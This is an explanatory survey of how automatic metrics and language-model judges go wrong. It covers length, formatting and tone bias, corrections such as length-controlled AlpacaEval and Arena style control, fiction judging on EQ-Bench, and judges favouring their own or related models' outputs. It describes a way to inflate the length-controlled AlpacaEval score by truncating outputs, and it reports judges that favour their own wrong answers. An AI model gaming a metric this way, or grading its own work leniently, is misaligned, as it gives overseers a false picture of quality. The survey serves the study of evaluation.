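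The conclusion about similarity applies less well to prompted judges. Prism-src's score is the probability that its model would write the text, whereas a prompted judge gives its score in answer to a separate question. A model might solve a maths problem clumsily and still give a neater solution a higher mark. The text a judge scores highest need not resemble its own writing, so researchers have to measure whether judges favour their own outputs.

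Instructions can also remove particular errors. Some translation metrics don't take the target language as an input, so they can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. A prompt can prevent this by stating the target language.

Still, judges based on language models can fail in the same way as other metrics. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) used two of them, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to choose among Chinese–English translations by minimum Bayes risk decoding. Each judge gave higher scores to the translations chosen with it, while all the metrics designed for translation gave them lower scores. The judges compared candidates with one another, so this wasn't strictly reference-free scoring.

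### Diagnosis or measurement

Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose a model's behaviour, not to measure progress. For example, the probability a language model assigns to a summary is a useful rough sign of fluency, but it is useless as a target because that language model would itself be rated the most "fluent" system. Where references are missing, they would spend the money on collecting some.

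In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) take nearly the opposite position. They argue that a translation is accurate if it preserves the meaning of the source, so evaluators should compare it with the source first and use a reference only as supporting evidence. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", "his" could refer to either man. A reference may have to specify one, and a metric that relies on it will then penalise a translation that keeps the ambiguity or specifies the other.

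They also tested how a good translation's score changes when its source or its reference is swapped for an unrelated one. The score from COMET, a metric that uses both, fell by 0.04 with the wrong source and 0.44 with the wrong reference. The newer metrics XCOMET-XXL and MetricX were more balanced, but their scores still changed more with the wrong reference on average. This is a fair criticism of how metrics use references, but it doesn't address the problem of optimisation, because a developer can also search for outputs that score well against the source.

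WMT has continued to use reference-free metrics, with people making the final decision. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic ranking that combined three reference-free metrics (two prompted judges and CometKiwi) with two metrics that used references. WMT used this ranking to choose which systems human raters would evaluate. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair. Its developers had trained it with rewards from a prompted judge and XCOMET-XXL, both closely related to metrics in the ranking.

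Human raters still put Shy-hunyuan-MT in the top group for Italian and Korean, but not for most languages. For Icelandic it scored 63 out of 100, compared with 78 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88 for the human translation. For Egyptian Arabic it scored 3, while GPT-4.1 scored 77 despite being far below it in the automatic ranking. Systems tended to write standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, which probably explains much of that gap. Two of the five metrics used references, but this didn't prevent the error in the automatic ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic results might favour systems that use metrics to choose their outputs.

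For the next round, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system except obvious outliers. But references became scarcer. Ten language pairs had no human reference, so Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built pseudo-references for those ten and six others. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used reference-free metrics to choose among the translations.

The first version of this selection chose 154 documents that a language-identification program flagged as in the wrong language, nine of them mistakenly. For Kazakh, 51 of the 198 selected translations were in Russian. A penalty for the wrong language reduced the number of flagged documents to zero but barely changed the metric's average score, so that score had hardly reflected the problem. The metrics were also poor at close decisions. On the previous year's data, they agreed with people about which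 of two translations was better only 56–58% of the time.

Even so, the finished pseudo-references ranked whole systems about as well as human references did. On the passages that had both, the Kendall's tau correlation with the human raters' ranking was 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human ones, where 1 means identical order. The test used one overlap measure and could not cover the ten pairs without human references.

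One system in that ranking, GPT-5.5, did benefit in the way Deutsch and colleagues would predict. It had written 23% of the pseudo-references and scored highest against them, but human raters placed it eighth.

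## Length, formatting and tone as sources of score

A judge with no reference answer can assess an output's length, formatting and tone far more easily than its correctness. Longer, tidier and more cheerful outputs can get higher scores from both model judges and human voters. These features are easy to change, since one extra line of instructions makes every answer longer. Training on another model's outputs can also give a model these habits without anyone intending it.

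Longer answers often contain more, so preferring them isn't always a bias. To isolate the bias, some researchers keep the content fixed and change only the presentation. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) starts from one answer, "the answer is (B), a forest", and rewrites it at a different length, in a different tone or with an authority cited. Human raters found no measurable difference in quality between the rewrites, so any change in a judge's score counts as bias. Most evidence about human voters comes from real votes, where longer answers usually differ in content too.

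### Rewriting the same answer

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five model judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. On 50 pairs, −0.12 is a difference of six pairs, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers may be chance. Sometimes the longer answer is better. When Soumik cut answers off partway, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

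Formatting had a larger effect. Markdown is a notation that chat sites display as headings, lists and bold type. When judges compared the same content in markdown and in plain prose, the score in favour of markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four models other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs are too few to show whether people slightly prefer markdown, but the four models' preference is clearly stronger.

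People's preference for longer answers depends on who they are and what they are reading. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared people and model judges on the same pairs of scientific answers, using statistical controls rather than holding the content fixed. In 12,249 comparisons by researchers, length had no reliable effect on the human choices, whereas Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers. In a second set of 169 pairs, people were 21 percentage points more likely to choose an answer if it was one standard deviation longer. But the same two models wrote all of those pairs, so the effect of length may partly reflect which model was better. Adding an instruction against length bias to the judges' prompt changed at most 3% of their decisions.

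Ordinary chat users seem to favour length more consistently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the company's voting leaderboard, where outputs 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than the competing output won 20% of votes, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Outputs that differ that much in length almost certainly have real differences in content too.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

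*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary outputs, which are AlpacaEval's baseline, with answers it gave when asked to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%. The model wrote new answers each time, so content varied as well as length, but a 41-point difference from one instruction is a serious problem for a benchmark meant to compare models.

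Their correction estimates the win rate a model would have if its outputs were as long as the baseline's. The first step fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and prompt x,

P(judge prefers m) = logistic((θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x),

where logistic(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The first term is the general difference in quality. In the second, Δ is the length of m's output minus the length of b's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and the ψ values allow difficulty to affect models differently.

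The second step sets Δ to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the predictions over all 805 prompts:

length-controlled win rate = 100 · mean over x of logistic((θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

Suppose a model has a quality term of −0.2 and a length coefficient φ_m of 1. On one prompt, the difficulty term is zero and the model's output is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) = 0.76, the regression predicts a win with probability logistic(0.56), or 64%. If the outputs were the same length, the predicted probability would be logistic(−0.2), or 45%.

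With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when its answers were concise to 51.6% when they were detailed. An older version of GPT-4, whose outputs were just over half as long as the baseline's, went from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% and rose 20 places. A Mistral-based model from the company Snorkel, whose outputs were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places. Open models with extra preference training lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the length bias.

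Correcting for length raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking wasn't adjusted for length at the time, so the closer match suggests that the judge had favoured length more than Arena's voters did, but it doesn't show that the corrected score is free of length bias.

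The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut most outputs to a few characters and keep in full only those that are about as long as the baseline's and much better. The short outputs lose, the regression attributes the losses to their length, and the predicted win rate at equal length goes up. On GPT-4's outputs, this trick produced a corrected score of 25.9%, while the ordinary win rate was 3.7%. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large values of φ_m, which reduced the corrected score to 12.2%.

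### Arena's style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applies a similar correction to human votes. It adds four style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each β is a model's strength, and multiplying it by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to rating points. The z values measure how the two outputs differ in length, headings, bold type and lists. If f_A and f_B are the counts of one such feature, then

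z = normalised (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B).

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so before normalisation, 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02. A program chooses the β and γ values that together make the recorded votes most probable, and the new ranking uses only the β values. The γ values are the same for every model, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each.

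Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Between two equally strong models, a model has a 56% chance of winning if its response is one normalised unit longer, and a 51% chance if it has one more normalised unit of lists. These estimates come from ordinary votes, so content wasn't held constant.

Suppose A wins 60% of votes against B, a lead of 70 rating points, and A's outputs are one unit longer but formatted alike. The length term accounts for 0.249 × 174, or 43, of those points. Style control reduces A's lead to 27 points, which predicts a win rate of 54%.

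Controlling for both length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th in the ranking and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed the same. Formatting affected some positions more than its small coefficients suggest. Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, compared with two for length alone. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so when length isn't in the regression, the formatting terms probably absorb some of length's effect.

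LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a follow-up from April 2025, adds emojis and tone to the analysis, using a language model to classify each output's tone from very negative to very positive. Emojis had almost no effect, with a coefficient of −0.004. Very positive outputs won 64% of votes against neutral ones, but after the regression controlled for length, formatting and the models involved, the tone coefficients were small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length. Very negative outputs also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, probably because, as Arena suggests, some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

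Adding the new terms still lowered the rankings of expressive models such as Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. But tone is only a rough measure of flattery. The classifier measures enthusiasm and encouragement, so it rates a cheerful answer about a film star's dog as very positive even though the answer barely compliments the user.

### When style carries real value

Both corrections remove only the effects of features included in the regression. Confident wording or vivid metaphors can still raise a model's score if voters or judges favour them.

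The corrections can also remove too much. When longer answers win partly because they are more complete, the regression counts that advantage as an effect of length. If half of the 43 points in the example above came from useful content, A's lead should be about 49 points, but the correction would leave it at 27. LMSYS cites step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

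Scale AI's adjustment for loading time may be a real case of this. Users on its leaderboard tended to prefer outputs that took longer to load, so its style control includes loading time along with length and markdown. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before it answers from second place to seventh. Scale AI suspects that users associate a wait with careful thought, which would make the adjustment fair. But if the reasoning made the answers better, the adjustment removed a deserved advantage.

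More votes of the same kind can't fully separate the effect of length from that of content, because the two vary together in those votes. LMSYS proposed randomised trials for that reason. A trial could show voters the same content at different lengths, as Soumik did with model judges.

### EQ-Bench and ornate prose

The effect of style on scores is harder to correct for in creative writing, because style is part of what the judge should be grading. EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 is a public leaderboard on which a language model judges short fiction. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation, describes how it works. Each model answers 32 prompts three times, for 96 pieces in total. The prompts target models' known weaknesses, such as humour, romance and unusual narrators, because on the previous version the judge could no longer tell the best models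 apart.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, first marks each piece against a rubric, and these marks determine the tested model's provisional rating. The judge then compares the tested model's pieces with those of similarly rated models on nine criteria, and gives the winner on each criterion one to five plus signs. A variant of the Elo system turns the results into a final rating, with larger margins counting for more.

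The benchmark's designers expected judges to favour long, ornate writing, so they cut every piece to 4,000 characters and included two criteria, out of nine, that penalise "flowery verbosity" and "gratuitous metaphor". They also acknowledge in the documentation that nothing controls for the judge preferring its own writing, and tell readers that the scores are no substitute for reading the pieces.

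Surge AI argues that these precautions fail. By its count, the benchmark's judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". Surge has a commercial interest here, since it sells human evaluation and runs a rival leaderboard, *Hemingway-bench*, judged by professional writers. The phrase "as little as" suggests that 43% was the lowest of several figures. Surge doesn't report the number of comparisons or how often its writers agreed with each other. If there were 100 two-way comparisons, a judge guessing at random would score 43% or lower about one time in ten. Surge describes the grader as based on Claude 3.7, so the figure may apply to an earlier version of the benchmark.

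In one of Surge's examples, the prompt asked for a story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. A model ranked second on EQ-Bench wrote a response with four metaphors in its first five sentences, including "More like a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past." Surge's judges unanimously preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash, but the EQ-Bench judge chose the ornate one.

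The judge preferred Gemini's story on both criteria meant to catch overwriting, by one plus sign for verbosity and two for poetic overload. But it preferred the ornate story on the other seven criteria by a total of 28 plus signs, including three for coherence, which Surge's expert thought the ornate story lacked. So adding a criterion against ornate prose may not help much if ornate prose also raises the scores on all the other criteria.

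In another example, a distraught mother needed help with a text message to her partner. The EQ-Bench judge favoured a stiff, structured draft and praised its "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure", qualities better suited to an essay. The draft also contradicted her account of who would look after the children. Surge chose these cases to make its point, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

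### Independent tests of fiction judges

Other studies also find that model judges are unreliable on fiction, though their figures vary widely. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum, treating the story with more upvotes as the better one. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes 73% of the time. Small models trained on similar pairs reached 78%.

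Before Fein and colleagues balanced the data for length, readers on the forum had preferred the longer story in 65% of pairs. A small model trained on the unbalanced data learned to choose the longer story in most cases.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) is a harder test, with 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for correctness and length. Prompted judges agreed with the human preferences 53.9% of the time, close to chance. Length alone does not explain the difference from the Reddit result, since Fein and colleagues also balanced length, and the two studies used different texts and readers.

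*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) offers a possible reason for the preference for metaphors. A model judge's scores for novelty predicted which of two texts experts preferred, but its scores for pragmaticality, roughly whether an expression makes sense in its context, did not. A judge with this weakness would rate the hound metaphor as unusual but would not detect that it makes little sense.

It also matters whose preferences a judge should match. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert judges in blind comparisons preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, while lay judges consistently preferred the AI writing. After the models were trained on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time, so they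 weren't simply hostile to machine prose. A model judge could therefore match lay readers fairly well and still disagree with experts.

This makes EQ-Bench's checks on judges less reassuring. In an early version of EQ-Bench's *Judgemark*, a candidate judge marked stories by 19 models on 36 criteria. It scored well if its marks separated the models clearly and correlated with Arena's ranking and EQ-Bench's main test, neither of which measures what professional writers think of fiction.

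*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* points out that marking stories one at a time also overlooks how similar a model's stories are to each other. A model that writes the same good story for every prompt could score well on most such benchmarks. EQ-Bench reports how often a model repeats words and phrases, but as a separate figure.

### Surge AI's review of Arena votes

Surge AI makes a similar complaint about human voters. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which it blames on users who skim for two seconds and reward length, formatting and emojis. The same commercial interest applies here. Surge doesn't say how it chose the votes, whether its reviewers knew the original results, or how it counted ties. Some disagreement is also normal, since two people disagreed 37% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 data when ties were allowed.

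Some of the votes were plainly wrong. In one, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly explained that they differ; their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. In another, the voter preferred an answer that placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

Arena's regressions support Surge on length and, to a lesser extent, on formatting, but not on emojis. Surge attributes the cake-pan vote to the wrong answer's greater confidence, but it didn't measure confidence or vary it while keeping the content fixed. In a related test of model judges, Hou and colleagues altered only the reference lists of scientific answers. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones made all four judges less likely to choose an answer, even though they couldn't look up the sources. Plausible wrong years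 had a larger effect than years in the future, which were obviously false.

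## Judges that prefer their own outputs and those of related models

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards related models, such as a smaller model in the same developer's series. Either can distort a benchmark, because the judge's developer often has other models in the ranking. A prompted judge does not necessarily favour its own outputs, so researchers have to test whether it does.

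Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models judge news summaries and found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found significant self-preference in GPT-4 and suggested a different cause. Their judges gave higher scores than human raters did to text with low *perplexity*, meaning text the judges could easily predict. A model can usually predict its own outputs easily.

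### Biased judge or better answers

A judge that favours its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time. This may partly reflect better answers, because the eight judges together ranked its answers first 69.3% of the time, and no other model exceeded 17.5%. Qwen 3.8 27B put its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, but it may still have favoured itself, because the other judges ranked its answers even lower than it did.

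Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate deserved votes from undeserved ones. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let L be how often the judge picks its own answer in those cases, and I how often it does so when its answer is worse. The judge's net bias is then

(1 − a)·I − a·(1 − L).

If a judge's own answer is better in 70 of 100 comparisons (a = 0.7), and the judge picks it in 90% of those (L = 0.9) and in 40% of the other 30 (I = 0.4), it picks itself 75 times. The net bias of 5 points is the difference between 12 undeserved wins and 7 deserved wins that the judge missed. Most recent studies concentrate on I, the rate at which the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse.

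### Tests on wrong answers

If a task has checkable answers, a program can identify those cases. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used IFEval, whose prompts contain instructions such as "no commas", and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. They turned each instruction or unit test into a yes-or-no criterion. Then they measured how often each of 12 judges passed a criterion that the output had actually failed, and compared the judge's own outputs with those of unrelated models:

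self-preference ratio = F_own / F_unrelated,

where F is the false-positive rate. A judge that passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5, and an even-handed judge has a ratio of 1.

On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.8), GPT-oss-120B (6.0) and GPT-5 (20). On IFEval, all but one judge had a ratio above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. So objective criteria don't prevent self-preference, although the bias was much smaller with them than in pairwise comparisons.

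GPT-5's ratio of 20 is large partly because it is divided by a small number. GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming criteria correctly, so it rarely passed other models' failing code. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. To check for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how often the 12 judges misjudged them. In the two hardest groups, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14. GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 and 2.0, neither clearly different from 1, though it remained higher on easier outputs.

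Roytburg and colleagues control for difficulty one question at a time. Suppose a judge has got a maths question wrong and must now choose between its own answer and a correct one. It may choose its own simply because it can't solve the problem. Their *Evaluator Quality Baseline* therefore replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asks the judge to choose again. Self-preference is whatever extra support the judge gives its own answer:

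Δ(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) − s(x, o_K, o_R).

Here s(x, A, B) is the probability that the judge votes for A over B on question x. The judge's own answer is o_J, the other model's is o_K, and o_R is an answer better than both. A paired t-test checks whether the average Δ is above zero. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1% and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of 34.1%, a self-preference of 20.0 points. That result covers only 20 questions.

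The researchers applied this baseline to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer came from another model, leaving 10.4%. In about half of the experiments, the result was no longer statistically significant. The drop is less dramatic than it sounds because the original figures counted every vote for the judge's own worse answer as bias, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%.

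The average also combines very different results from individual judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the remaining self-preference of the Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B. Llama 3.2 3B had a self-preference of −12.6 points, meaning it favoured other models' wrong answers over its own.

A large model's wrong answers might be better argued than the ones that replaced them. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only models of similar overall accuracy, and again using only answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's. Both versions gave similar but less precise results. The second is especially useful because a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one should favour it whoever wrote it. But most of the judges were small or mid-sized open models from 2024, and for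 open-ended tasks other models decided which answer was worse.

### One answer, several judges

Open-ended answers can't be marked right or wrong by a program, but researchers can keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari and colleagues define a model's *answer rank bias* as

D = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from its own judge).

Lower ranks are better, so a positive D means the judge ranks the answer higher than the others do. D averaged 1.22 places out of a possible seven, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7.

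The average gap of 1.22 places is slightly inflated because the other judges also promote their own answers. If every judge moves its own answer up by s places, it pushes the other seven down by an average of s/7. The measured gap is then s + s/7 = 8s/7, so a gap of 1.22 corresponds to a real shift of about 1.07 places.

A single judge's bias figure is also limited by how highly the other judges already rank its answers. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 is in the middle of the list, but the other judges ranked its answers about second, so it could hardly have gained more than one place. That its figure is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's therefore doesn't show that it is a fairer judge.

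Ranks are still more informative here than marks. GPT-5.6 Terra marked every model's answers strictly and gave its own 0.75 points less, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher. The bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the same models judged 200 simulated consultations with patients.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to family preference in *Who Judges Matters*. They used models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and had a judge from each compare outputs from every pair of families on 194 prompts. They ran each comparison in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements, and no judge saw its own outputs.

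Comparing a judge with other judges on the same outputs separates its bias toward its own family from differences in output quality. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen outputs in 62.0% of comparisons, counting ties as half, while the other three judges preferred them in 54.4%. The Yi judge preferred Yi outputs in 49.7%, while the other three preferred them in 42.1%. Each family therefore gained 7.6 points from its own judge. Across all four families the gain averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Comparing each judge's preference for its own family with its average preference for the others is misleading, because Qwen's outputs were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. That comparison suggests a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge (62.0% against 46.0%) and none for the Yi judge (49.7% against 50.1%).

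An outside panel can be wrong, however, and a judge that scores an answer correctly when the panel does not will look biased. Pombal and colleagues faced this problem on HealthBench, where they used a majority vote of five models as the standard. Against that standard, and after adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated its own outputs by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for their own. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed the physician review that would show which judges were closer to expert opinion.

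Awuni and colleagues had two graduate-level researchers label 400 pairs of outputs without knowing which models wrote them, and the two agreed on 266. Adding these human verdicts to the regression barely changed the family effect, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. The effect should have shrunk if family preference were a response to quality. The labels are too noisy to rule out small differences in quality, but quality probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

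### Self-recognition and familiarity

If judges favour text because they recognise it as their own, models that are better at recognising their own outputs should show stronger self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found this pattern too, and self-preference was more closely related to recognition and output length than to perplexity. But the Evaluator Quality Baseline makes the original evidence from news summaries look weaker. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compared a worse summary with a better one, they were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for the worse one if they had written it. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so these figures depend on its judgement. If the figures are right, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had no self-preference that recognition could explain.

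Another way to test recognition is to tell the judge who wrote the text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then rate the selections from 1 to 7. Labeling a selection "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on average, whoever had made it. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own. In a second test on research proposals, the same change of label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores.

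Ansari and colleagues got a different result when they showed judges the name of the model behind each answer. On the same 200 questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, a reduction of about 8%. The two findings may be compatible. The label "Your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's own, whereas "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge recognizes the name as its own. A model's reputation could also affect its scores when its name is shown.

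Under the familiarity explanation, a judge can favour its own family's outputs without recognising them. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each output was to each judge, using the output's first 400 characters. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for outputs from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50% and 25% per token. Adding predictability to the regression reduced the family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

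This is the best evidence for familiarity from the recent studies, but it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Models in one family may have learned similar criteria for what a good answer contains, which would make their outputs both more predictable to each other and more highly rated by each other. A direct test would change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same.

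Chae and colleagues use their unlabelled ratings to argue against the familiarity explanation. The models' choices of story elements were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection in 50.7% of cases. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, the average gap was 0.003 points.

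The experiment is only limited evidence against the familiarity explanation. Every selection used sentences from the same list in shuffled order, so no judge saw its own wording. This removed most of what would make a text predictable or recognisable to the judge. The result does suggest that self-preference depends heavily on wording. Individual judges differed a good deal, so an average self-preference near zero doesn't mean that every judge was fair.

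Length may also contribute, but not consistently. In the medical study, judges favoured their own answers less when those answers were longer than usual, but favoured their own consultations more when those were longer than usual.

### Excluding relatives, mixing judges and rewriting outputs

The simplest remedy is to not let a judge grade outputs from its own model family. *League of LLMs* does part of this by having every model grade all answers except its own, but a judge can still favor answers from related models. Even if the whole family were excluded, the judge would still grade models from other companies that trained on its outputs.

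Exclusion can also make a ranking unfair, because different models are then graded by different judges. Suppose one of eight models marks everything a point lower than the others do. Each of the other seven models has that strict judge among its seven graders, which lowers its average by 0.14 points, but the strict judge's own answers aren't marked down. Evaluators can avoid this by correcting for each judge's strictness, or by using only judges from families that aren't in the ranking, though that may rule out the most capable judges.

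A panel of judges from different model families can include related judges while giving each of them less influence. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of judges from five families on IFEval. The panel showed less self-preference than each judge did alone and was at least as accurate, but some bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the number of families. Dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed reduced the bias further, but it may also remove the hardest ones.

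A model family with a judge on a mixed panel still has an advantage over a family without one. Awuni and colleagues measured an average gain of 6.7 points from a related judge, so one related judge among four adds about 1.7 points to a model's average support. The median gap between neighbours in AlpacaEval 2.0's top ten was 1.09 points in May 2026. The scales differ, but an advantage of this size could matter in a close ranking. If both models in a comparison have a related judge on the panel, the advantages partly cancel.

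Changing the panel can also change which model wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across the four families with one in which a judge shared a family with one of the two models. The result differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Using only the Gemma judge changed the result in 58.3%, but much of that was position bias, since this judge reversed its choice in 78.8% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Publishing each judge's results separately would let readers see whether a model's ranking depends on judges from its own family.

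Asking judges to reason more has not reliably reduced self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on IFEval with greater reasoning effort. In the re-analysis by Roytburg and colleagues, written reasoning reduced the bias for some judges but appeared to increase it for Qwen models.

Rewriting answers is meant to remove clues that a judge might recognise. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested synonym replacement and paraphrasing on answers to reading-comprehension questions. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the set-up with three judges and found that two had no self-preference. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B favoured their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 and 7.6 points. Only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own, by 6.5 points. Tests of rewriting therefore need the same baseline of other models' wrong answers.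 Without it, researchers may credit rewriting with removing a bias that the judge never had.

Rewriting also changes the text that the benchmark is supposed to grade. A paraphrase can introduce a mistake or make a clumsy explanation clearer. These changes may not matter much when the answer is a single choice from a list, but they do in a test of fiction or advice.

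## Models trained to copy another model's output

A developer can improve a language model cheaply by training it on a stronger model's responses. Researchers call this imitation or *distillation*. The stronger model is the *teacher* and the weaker one is the *student*. Students tend to learn a teacher's wording, layout and tone more readily than its knowledge. A judge that gives high scores to the teacher's style can then overrate the student, even if a different company built the student.

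### Students of ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023 several groups released models trained on ChatGPT's output, and the developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such models were that good in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which.

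The workers rated about 70% of the students' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4 showed the same trends when used as a judge. But the students did no better than their base models on tests with answer keys. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7B base model scored 17% and its student 10%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Adding more imitation data didn't help.

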